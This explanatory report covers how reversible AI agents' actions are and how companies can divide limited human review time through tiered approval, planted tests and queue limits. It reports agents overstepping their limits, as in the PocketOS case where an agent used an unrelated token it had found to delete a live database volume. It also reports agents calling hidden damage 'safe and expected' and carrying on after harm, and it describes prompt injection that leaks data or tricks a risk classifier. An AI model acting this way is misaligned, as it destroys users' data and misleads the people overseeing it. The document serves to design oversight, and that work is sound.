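*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as exactly restorable only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log that lists the deleted rows meets only the first condition. Other actions that change something fall into three lower classes: compensable (a further action can reach an acceptable result at a known cost), hard to recover (recovery takes outside help or open-ended effort), and irreversible. A public post counts as irreversible even if the agent can delete it, because people may already have read it.

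### Undo and compensation

An undo returns things to how they were, whereas a compensating action adds a new event that offsets the old one. If an agent pays the wrong supplier £8,000 and the supplier returns it a week later, the company gets its money back but has still paid any bank fees and gone without the money for that week. It also had to rely on the supplier to cooperate. A correction sent after a mistaken email is weaker still, because the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

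Even a command that looks like an exact undo can leave something behind. When Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a database table with automatic row numbers and then delete it, the database kept an empty internal table it had made to count the rows. The leftover table is harmless, but cancelling a flight may incur a £60 fee.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, quantify this difference. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating step loses points for whatever it can't restore, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software refuses any action that scores below 0.8. For example, if a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7 and the software refuses it. People set these values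 by hand for each tool, so the score's accuracy depends on their judgement.

### How software makes actions reversible

A snapshot is a copy of the state taken just before an action. The software makes the copy, confirms that the copying succeeded, lets the agent act, and restores the copy if somebody finds a mistake. If the copying fails, the software should treat the action as irreversible.

Undoing an agent's change by restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that a simulated colleague edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change when the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the current file unchanged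 for a person to resolve.

Version history works like a long series of snapshots. Programmers mostly use Git, which stores a version of a project each time somebody commits a change, so they can compare versions and return to an earlier one. But the user has to undo the right commit. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague committed a change after the agent did, and a command meant to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's from the history instead. Git also doesn't store files that nobody has told it to track, and these are often the sensitive ones, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

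With soft deletion, the database would mark the 41,212 customer records as deleted and hide them from the company's other programs. An administrator could restore them by clearing the mark, until a cleanup program permanently removed them after, say, ninety days. The company would still hold the data until then, which could be a problem if a customer has a legal right to have it erased.

Staging and delayed sending postpone an action's effect rather than reversing it. Staging holds the agent's changes in a separate area while the agent continues as though they were real. A person then reviews the combined result, and the software applies or discards it. Delayed sending holds an email in an outbox for a short time, during which the sender can cancel it.

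A dry run can make reversing an action unnecessary, though it doesn't make the action reversible either. The software reports what a command would do without carrying it out. For the customer records, it could run a search with the same `last_login` condition and show how many matching customers had bought something this year. The administrator would see the mistake while every record still existed. However, the result may be out of date by the time the real command runs.

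### A file system built for agents

The file system YoloFS asks the user before a build script can read her login key, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. For changes to files, it combines several of the methods above. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes how it handles each change:

1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it.
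2. A map tells the agent's programs which version of each file to open, so to the agent the changes look real.
3. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, in case going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user sees the overall changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

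The researchers tested this with 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that tidied the code, also did hidden damage. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. After one installation script overwrote the project's settings, for instance, Claude called the new contents "safe and expected".

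In those three cases the original files were still intact, and a user could have discarded the changes. But the experiment had no human reviewer, so we don't know how many users would have done so. The damage the agent accepted looked like part of the task, and a hurried user may well accept it too. With only eleven tasks, the agent's true rate of noticing such damage could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%, even if those tasks were typical.

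On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.9 times per task without YoloFS and 0.4 times with it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. These figures overstate the saving because they count only interruptions while the agent was working, not the time the user would spend reviewing the changes at the end.

YoloFS hardly slows the computer down. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. But it protects only files, and the protection ends once the user commits the changes.

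### Rolling back the agent as well

When files are restored after an agent's mistake, the record of its work in the agent's context has to match them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the agent's environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can use what it learned.

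Restoring an agent's earlier context can itself cause harm. For example, an agent might pay a supplier and then crash. If the software restores it to a point before the payment, the agent has no record of the payment and pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes recovery systems that address this by logging outside effects or storing a compensating action for each one. It concludes that none of them removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached another company's systems.

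Rollback is still uncommon in research on long-running agents. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed include any way to roll back.

### Why undo depends on somebody noticing

Without prior review, a backup that restores 90% of the data leaves 28% of the harm on average if somebody notices the problem in time in 80% of cases (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). With the same backup, 82% of the harm remains if somebody notices in time in only 20% of cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.9).

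An inattentive reviewer does no better. If the reviewer is like Anthropic's testers (d = 0.136), about 86% of the harm from irreversible actions remains. The backup is far safer than this with good monitoring, but only slightly safer if nobody checks it in time.

The same arithmetic shows what a company gives up if it stops asking for approval of actions it can undo:

| Reviewer's detection rate (d) | Residual harm with approval and undo | Residual harm with undo alone |
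|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both rows assume q = 0.8, r = 0.9 and full coverage and enforcement. Dropping the approval step removes every prompt and adds very little harm if the reviewer is inattentive. It more than doubles the remaining harm if the reviewer is good, so even a reversible action may be worth reviewing when the harm would be large.

How long the company has to notice a mistake can matter as much as how good the backup is. Suppose the company finds half of the remaining undiscovered mistakes every three days, and r stays at 0.9.

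| Time limit for recovery | Noticed in time (q) | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 6 days | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 30 days | Almost 1 | 0.10 |

These time limits are realistic. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers daily backups kept for six days, weekly backups kept for a month and monthly backups kept for three months. But the last row is too optimistic, because r falls as time passes. A weekly backup may already be six days old when the agent deletes the data, and restoring it three weeks later means combining it with every change made since.

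The reports of file damage by agents give some idea of r. Where the outcome was known, users lost everything affected in 23% of reports, lost some of it in 17%, recovered it with considerable effort in 29% and recovered it easily in 31%. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they noticed, but this is a poor estimate of q because people can't report damage they haven't noticed. The agents seldom helped, and in 68% of the reports that recorded their reaction, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

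### Two deleted databases

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It sent the command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

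The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. More than 30 hours later, according to Crane, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Railway eventually recovered all the data. According to a customer's post in the company's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway used its own disaster backups. The data therefore survived in a copy that PocketOS's own token evidently couldn't delete. By the standard for exact restoration, the action was hard to recover rather than reversible, since only Railway could help. The car-rental companies still went at least a day without their current data.

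Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's explanation as accepting some of the blame.

Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asks about a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, and a Railway employee replies that deletion by that route is immediate and permanent. The customer who mentioned the disaster backups had deleted data inside a database, not the volume that held it, and was told that this was a very different situation because Railway's safeguards were for the loss of a whole volume.

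A second case ended worse. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I'm to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

### When somebody misjudges reversibility

Both agents may have known what the command did but been wrong about where they were running it. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a separate copy for trying out changes. Such explanations are weak evidence, but this one would fit what happened. Deleting a test database is usually harmless because somebody can create another, but the same command can end a business if it is run on live data, so a label attached to the command can't show whether running it is safe.

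Closing a browser tab is reversible in some cases and not in others. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it from the browser's history. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" would have been right in every case. They used different settings and methods for Safari, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference between Safari and the other two.

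There is little evidence on how well people judge reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a list of 536 agent tools with a reversibility class for each, and Sufi then rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was more cautious for 67 and was less cautious for six. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the correct answers and, for most of the tools, Sufi was approving ratings that an AI model had suggested. It does show how much the ratings depend on the definition of reversibility, since some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might happen to see a change.

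The model also made mistakes, such as rating one browser tool as having no effect even though it has an option to write a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval prompts make reversibility clearer. That would help only if the prompts are accurate, so the software should check that a usable backup exists instead of relying on a model's judgment of whether the action sounds reversible.

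Judging each action separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination. Suppose an agent that is short of disk space deletes yesterday's backup of the customer database. That step is recoverable, because the agent can make a new backup from the database. An hour later it deletes the database, which could have been restored if the backup still existed. Software that classified both steps before the first one ran would allow both, and the data would be lost. To prevent this, the software has to check again, just before the second step, whether the backup still exists.

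Reading a private file changes nothing and opening a web page usually seems harmless, but together they can also cause irreversible harm, because an agent can leak what it has read by putting it into a web address. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that treats any action capable of sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have required approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every change. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made 1,904 approval requests, only nine more requests than the simpler rule.

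The whole advantage came from treating web pages as a possible leak. Nobody answered the prompts, and a reviewer who saw only an ordinary web address might have approved it.

The agent may also be able to delete or change whatever makes its actions reversible. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete. PocketOS's token could delete the volume that held the backups. A backup should count towards r only if it is in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't change and somebody has tried restoring it.

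### How many approvals can undo replace?

How much oversight reversibility saves depends heavily on the kind of work. In Waghmare and Sufi's list, 333 of the 536 tools change nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Of the other 203, 31 (15%) are labeled restorable and 115 (57%) irreversible in the draft labels. If a company exempted only restorable changes from approval, most of its tools that change anything would still need it. However, the list doesn't show how often agents use each tool, and a coding agent may spend most of its time editing files.

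The recorded runs, which came from simulated tasks such as handling airline bookings and shop orders, suggest that the saving can be tiny. Waghmare and Sufi calculated what would happen if the software saved a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, and then skipped the approval. In the harmless runs, the number of prompts would have fallen from 1,904 to 1,903. By contrast, YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in its routine tasks, which consisted entirely of work on files.

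Refusing everything that the software can't reverse would save reviewers' time too, but it makes many agents less useful. Kang and colleagues tested their 0.8 threshold with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task-completion scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because the software blocked bookings they would have got wrong. But the largest model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers often want things that nobody can fully reverse, such as a changed order. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm such actions, but published comparative results only for the version that refuses them.

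## How should limited reviewer time be divided among actions?

In many kinds of work, the ability to undo actions can't replace most approvals, so people still have to read the requests, which is expensive. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for running the model. The proportions will differ for other agents, but the expense explains why companies want to ration review.

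The usual approach is to sort actions into risk tiers and spend most of the reviewers' time on the riskiest. Governments and vendors have published several schemes of this kind, but the schemes leave open much of what makes approval strong or weak.

### What the published schemes settle

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare how developers and governments manage the risks of agents. They propose matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation using the agent would decide where to use prior approval, live monitoring, batch review or AI-assisted review. Their principle on human oversight assigns duties to organisations such as developers and deployers, but doesn't specify how many people should review an action or what kind of person should do it.

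The evidence cited for tiered review mostly concerns the weakness of existing approval prompts, and none of it tests whether tiers prevent more harm. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Anthropic's data on real use suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

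The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists four kinds of action that may need approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, unusual ones (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median) and any that the user has asked to approve. It says reviewers should have the expertise to judge the action and training in how agents fail. If nobody can be reached, the software should refuse the action. The guidance on oversight doesn't say how many people should approve an action.

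IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies. In one, the business-software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits some of the actions biweekly |
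| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes | The agent isn't allowed to act |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences, but not how many mistakes the agent made or how many the engineers caught.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published a framework for finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. Under SAFR, software checks each proposed action against the agent's permissions and limits, then allows it, allows it but flags it for review, pauses it for a person, or refuses it.

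SAFR therefore sets the timing of review. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) doesn't mention who should review a paused payment or how many people must agree. It also says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. WealthBriefingAsia's *Compliance Corner* (2026) reports MAS's statement that industry participants have tested the framework in several use cases, but gives no results.

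Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* links the number of reviewers to the risk of the action. An agent may read data without approval but needs one person's approval for a low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, and the customer decides whether that means several reviewers.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions differently. Low-risk reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk ones run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person's approval. A small reversible change, such as adding a line to an internal file, needs one approval under the first page's tiers and none under AWS's. Neither page cites evidence that its tiers work, and AWS sells the services it recommends for building them.

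| Scheme | Number of reviewers | Roles | Timing | Reversibility | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) | Open | Duties of organisations | Lists options for the deployer | Helps determine the oversight | On approval fatigue, not on tiers |
| IMDA | Open | Expertise and training | Before sensitive actions, plus monitoring | Irreversible actions are a trigger for approval | Companies' own case studies |
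| SAFR, as Baker McKenzie summarises it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Check before every action | Records to support later remedies | None mentioned |
| AWS | None, one or possibly several | Backup reviewers, but not their expertise | Before the action, or notice while it runs | Helps determine the tier | None |

### Dividing six hours among 1,000 actions

None of this guidance covers how to decide how many minutes to spend reviewing each kind of action. A small calculation can help, though all its inputs are invented. It assumes that every action reaches the right reviewer and that every refusal stops the action.

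A company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and one in a hundred of each kind is harmful.

| Kind of action | Actions a day | Harmful ones a day | Harm from each, in units | Share that recovery removes | Harm left a day without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed | 900 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Partly reversible | 90 | 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Irreversible | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | None | 100 |

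Without review, 105.4 units of harm remain on an average day, and the ten irreversible actions account for 95% of it.

Two reviewers have 360 minutes between them. If they spend the same time on every action, each action gets about 22 seconds. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of harmful actions at that speed (d = 0.3). The remaining harm is 0.7 × 105.4, or 73.8 units a day.

They could instead divide the time by tier:

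1. Both people review each irreversible action separately for ten minutes, which takes 200 minutes. If each catches 60% and their misses are independent, together they catch 84% and leave 16 units.
2. One person spends a minute on each partly reversible action, which takes 90 minutes. At d = 0.4, this leaves 2.7 units.
3. They use the last 70 minutes to sample easily reversed actions after these have run. The calculation gives them no credit for this, so 0.9 units remain.

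The total is 19.6 units, about a quarter of what equal review leaves. A harmful irreversible action gets through about once every two months under tiered review, compared with about once every two weeks under equal review.

The tiers also interfere less with useful work. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless actions in a quick review and 10% in a ten-minute review, equal review blocks about 50 harmless actions a day, while the tiers block about six.

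Dividing the harm that each kind of review prevents by the time it takes shows where an extra minute would do the most good. The first ten-minute review of the irreversible actions prevents 60 units of harm in 100 minutes, or 0.6 a minute. The second prevents 0.24 a minute, and the one-minute reviews of partly reversible actions prevent only 0.02. Even a perfect review of every partly reversible action would prevent only another 2.7 units. The second reviewer is therefore a better use of time even if she prevents only 3 units, an eighth of the 24 expected if the two reviewers err independently.

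### How sensitive is the result?

The tiers depend on several optimistic assumptions.

| Assumption | Harm left a day |
|---|---|
| Equal review | 73.8 |
| Tiers, as above | 19.6 |
| Tiers, but the second reviewer adds nothing | 43.6 |
| Tiers, but a tenth of irreversible actions are misfiled as safe and run unreviewed | 28.0 |
| Tiers, with both of these problems | 49.6 |
| Tiers, but neither the extra time nor the second reviewer improves detection | About 74 |

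The second reviewer's independence matters more than the misfiling. Two reviewers who make all the same mistakes leave 24 more units than two independent reviewers, and experiments on double-checking give little reason to expect full independence.

In the last row, the advantage disappears. Putting all the time into ten actions helps only if people catch more when they look for longer. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The programmers who resolved silent defects had spent longer on those tasks, but nobody had assigned them the extra time. Anthropic's testers could read the whole dangerous command, so ten more minutes might not have helped them. Reviewers need something to do with the extra time, such as independently counting the affected customers or opening the file the agent wants to send.

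The company could also follow Dayos and stop its agents from taking irreversible actions. If people still spent a minute reviewing each partly reversible action, which takes a quarter of the review time, the agents would cause about 3.6 units of harm a day. But people would have to do the ten irreversible tasks themselves, and they make mistakes too.

### Does tiering just move the risk into the classification?

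A person who reviews every action has some chance of noticing any harmful one. With tiers, an irreversible action that the software classifies as safe gets no review before it is taken. Critics can reasonably object that the company has only moved the risk from the reviewer to whoever wrote the tiers.

Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier, treating them as fully reversible because somebody can cancel the access later. But if the agent gives a stranger access to the payroll files, cancelling it at the next audit doesn't undo what he has already read. Asking the user to confirm the request doesn't help either, because the stranger would be the one confirming it.

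An attacker may also be able to influence the classification. AWS warns that if a language model classifies a request by reading the untrusted content associated with it, hostile text in that content could cause the model to mark the request as low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision. A model may suggest a classification, but the rules must check it.

Tiers can also weaken over time, because when a reviewer permanently approves a pattern of commands, later commands that match it move into a lower tier without anyone reclassifying them. AWS would exclude higher-risk operations from such approvals or require people to renew them. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA describes, does roughly the opposite by default. Approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent, even though a shell command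 can do far more damage. CodeBuddy does, however, ask again if a command looks suspicious.

Tiered review can still be safer than equal review, even though the objection is right that classification becomes the weak point. In the example, the company would have to misclassify about 65% of irreversible actions before the tiers did as badly as equal review. If the second reviewer caught nothing that the first missed, the figure would still be about 50%.

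However, the advantage of using tiers depends on the share of *harmful* actions that end up in the wrong tier. If an attacker gets half of the harmful irreversible actions filed as safe, 61.6 units remain even if the software misfiles hardly anything else. The tiers then have only a small advantage, which disappears if the attacker gets two-thirds of those actions filed as safe.

People can look for classification errors before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with reviewers' lapses. Suppose the agents take one misfiled irreversible action a day. Only one in a hundred of those is harmful, so an accident might not reveal the error for months. A reviewer who samples the supposedly safe actions can find it sooner, because she only needs to check whether each action can be undone. At 20 seconds each, she can check 210 actions in 70 minutes. The chance that her sample includes at least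 one of the misfiled actions within a week is about 84%. Once she recognises it, the company can move every action of that kind to the right tier.

The safe default for unclassified actions is the strictest tier. IMDA recommends refusing an action if no approval policy covers it. But this caution can quickly use up reviewers' time. If the software wrongly sent four safe actions a day to the top tier, reviewing them would take 80 minutes, more than the reviewers have for sampling.

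### How long should an agent have to earn its freedom?

Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. This works best for frequent actions. The company's agents take 900 easily reversed actions a day, so the company quickly learns how often they get those actions wrong.

Irreversible actions need a much longer record without harm before the company can stop reviewing them. At ten a day, it would take 30 days without a harmful action to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 is harmful, and that rate would still be far too high to stop review. For unreviewed irreversible actions to do as little harm as the easily reversed ones, only about one in 11,000 could be harmful. Showing that would take about nine years without a harmful action, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

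The record also has to be accurate. If nobody checks what the agent did, a month without reported harm may mean only that nobody noticed any.

### Testing reviewers with planted requests

The calculation needs a value for d, which a company can measure by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags. IMDA's advice on deploying the agent OpenClaw recommends a similar test before launch, in which disallowed actions are attempted to verify that the restrictions and the human check work. That test shows whether the gate holds the action, but not whether a reviewer will still be paying attention months later.

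A planted test could work like this:

1. Somebody outside the review team writes harmful requests, drawing on past incidents and near misses. For each one, she also writes a harmless twin, such as the same deletion with a correct condition.
2. The software puts them into the ordinary queue at random times, with the usual display. The reviewers know that tests happen but not when.
3. A separate control blocks every planted request from running, whatever the reviewer decides.
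4. The software records the verdict, the time taken, the length of the queue and how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day.
5. The reviewer learns the result soon afterwards, so that the test also gives her practice.

The harmless twins measure false refusals. If a reviewer refuses 18 of 30 harmful requests and 17 of their 30 harmless twins, she can hardly tell them apart. The company should also have somebody recheck a sample of the real requests she refused, because the twins may be harder to judge than ordinary requests.

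Thirty planted requests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 18 of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 77%. In the example, if both reviewers' rates were in that range and their misses were independent, the remaining harm could be anywhere from about 9 to 38 units a day. If she caught the same share of 120 planted requests, the interval would narrow to about 51% to 69%.

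The company can also learn whether a second reviewer is worth having by giving both reviewers the same planted requests. Suppose each misses 12 of 30. If their misses are independent, about five requests should get past both, but if they miss the same 12, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Planting harmful requests to test reviewers changes the refusal rate being measured. One planted irreversible request a day would raise the share of harmful requests in that tier from 1% to 10%, and people refuse more readily when harmful requests are common. The measured rate may therefore be too high for a reviewer who sees no tests. A company could benefit from this effect by running the tests permanently, which would take 20 of its 360 minutes of review time a day.

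The test results will probably also overstate how well reviewers would catch harms that nobody has thought of. The person who writes the tests can plant only mistakes she understands, and her colleagues are likely to know about many of them too.

### Why override rates mislead

Counting how often reviewers refuse or change an action takes much less work. IMDA recommends tracking this override rate because a low one may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But neither the override rate nor Claude Code's 97% approval rate is enough on its own to determine what share of harmful actions people stop.

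Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a reviewer refuses 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Her override rate is 5.6%. Two very different changes would bring it down to 5.1%:

| What changed | Harmful requests | Detection rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100 | 60% | 5.6% |
| The agent became ten times safer | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 5.1% |
| The reviewer almost stopped catching harm | 1 in 100 | 14% | 5.1% |

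Most of her refusals are mistaken in all three cases, so the number hardly changes when something important happens. A target would make this worse, because a reviewer could meet it by refusing a few more harmless requests. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. That can be useful, but the reviewer who refuses least may handle the easiest requests.

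A low override rate isn't a good reason to abolish a checkpoint, either. If the agent in the example became a hundred times safer, only one in 10,000 irreversible actions would need stopping, or one every thousand days at ten actions a day, but each one that went through would still cause a loss of 1,000 units. The Business Times piece makes the related point that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.

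A very short decision time is a warning sign. If the evidence takes 40 seconds to read, a reviewer who approves in three seconds hasn't read it. A long decision time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the request open during lunch. Experienced reviewers may be fast for good reasons, so the company should compare decision times with the results of planted tests before drawing conclusions about anyone.

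### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

In systems with several agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). A team can add an agent in minutes but may need months to add a reviewer who understands the payment service.

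Queues become long well before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others. If a decision takes S minutes on average and one reviewer is busy for a share u of her time, a request takes an average of

**S / (1 − u)**

minutes from arrival to decision. With five-minute decisions, that is 10 minutes if she is busy half the time, 25 minutes at 80% and 100 minutes at 95%. A manager who tries to keep reviewers fully occupied will therefore produce long delays, and with them pressure to click faster.

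In the example, approvals take 290 of the 360 minutes, or 81%. The remaining 70 minutes go to sampling. Sampling can wait when the queue is long, but if nobody ever does it, the company will stop finding misfiled actions.

If the number of actions grew by half, approvals would need 435 minutes a day. The backlog would grow by 75 minutes every day, and after five days it would exceed a full day's review. AWS recommends monitoring queue length, which would reveal the growing backlog early. The company would then have to slow the agents down, add reviewers or review less.

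The harm from reviewing less depends greatly on which reviews are cut. Ending the one-minute reviews of partly reversible actions would save 135 minutes a day and add 2.7 units of harm. Dropping the second reviewer of irreversible actions would save 150 minutes a day and add as much as 36 units. A hurried manager might well choose the second option, because having two people read the same request looks like duplication.

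The number of requests a reviewer handles matters as well as the time they take. Even with the tiers, each reviewer in the example decides on about 55 requests a day, ten of them irreversible. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often after 50 or more prompts. That result doesn't set a limit for other reviewers, but it is a reason to review irreversible requests first and to bring in a fresh reviewer for any that arrive at the end of the day.

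A company could look for its own limit by comparing how many planted tests reviewers catch at different times of day, though it would need many tests. If a reviewer caught 11 of 15 in the morning and 7 of 15 in the afternoon, the difference could easily be chance.
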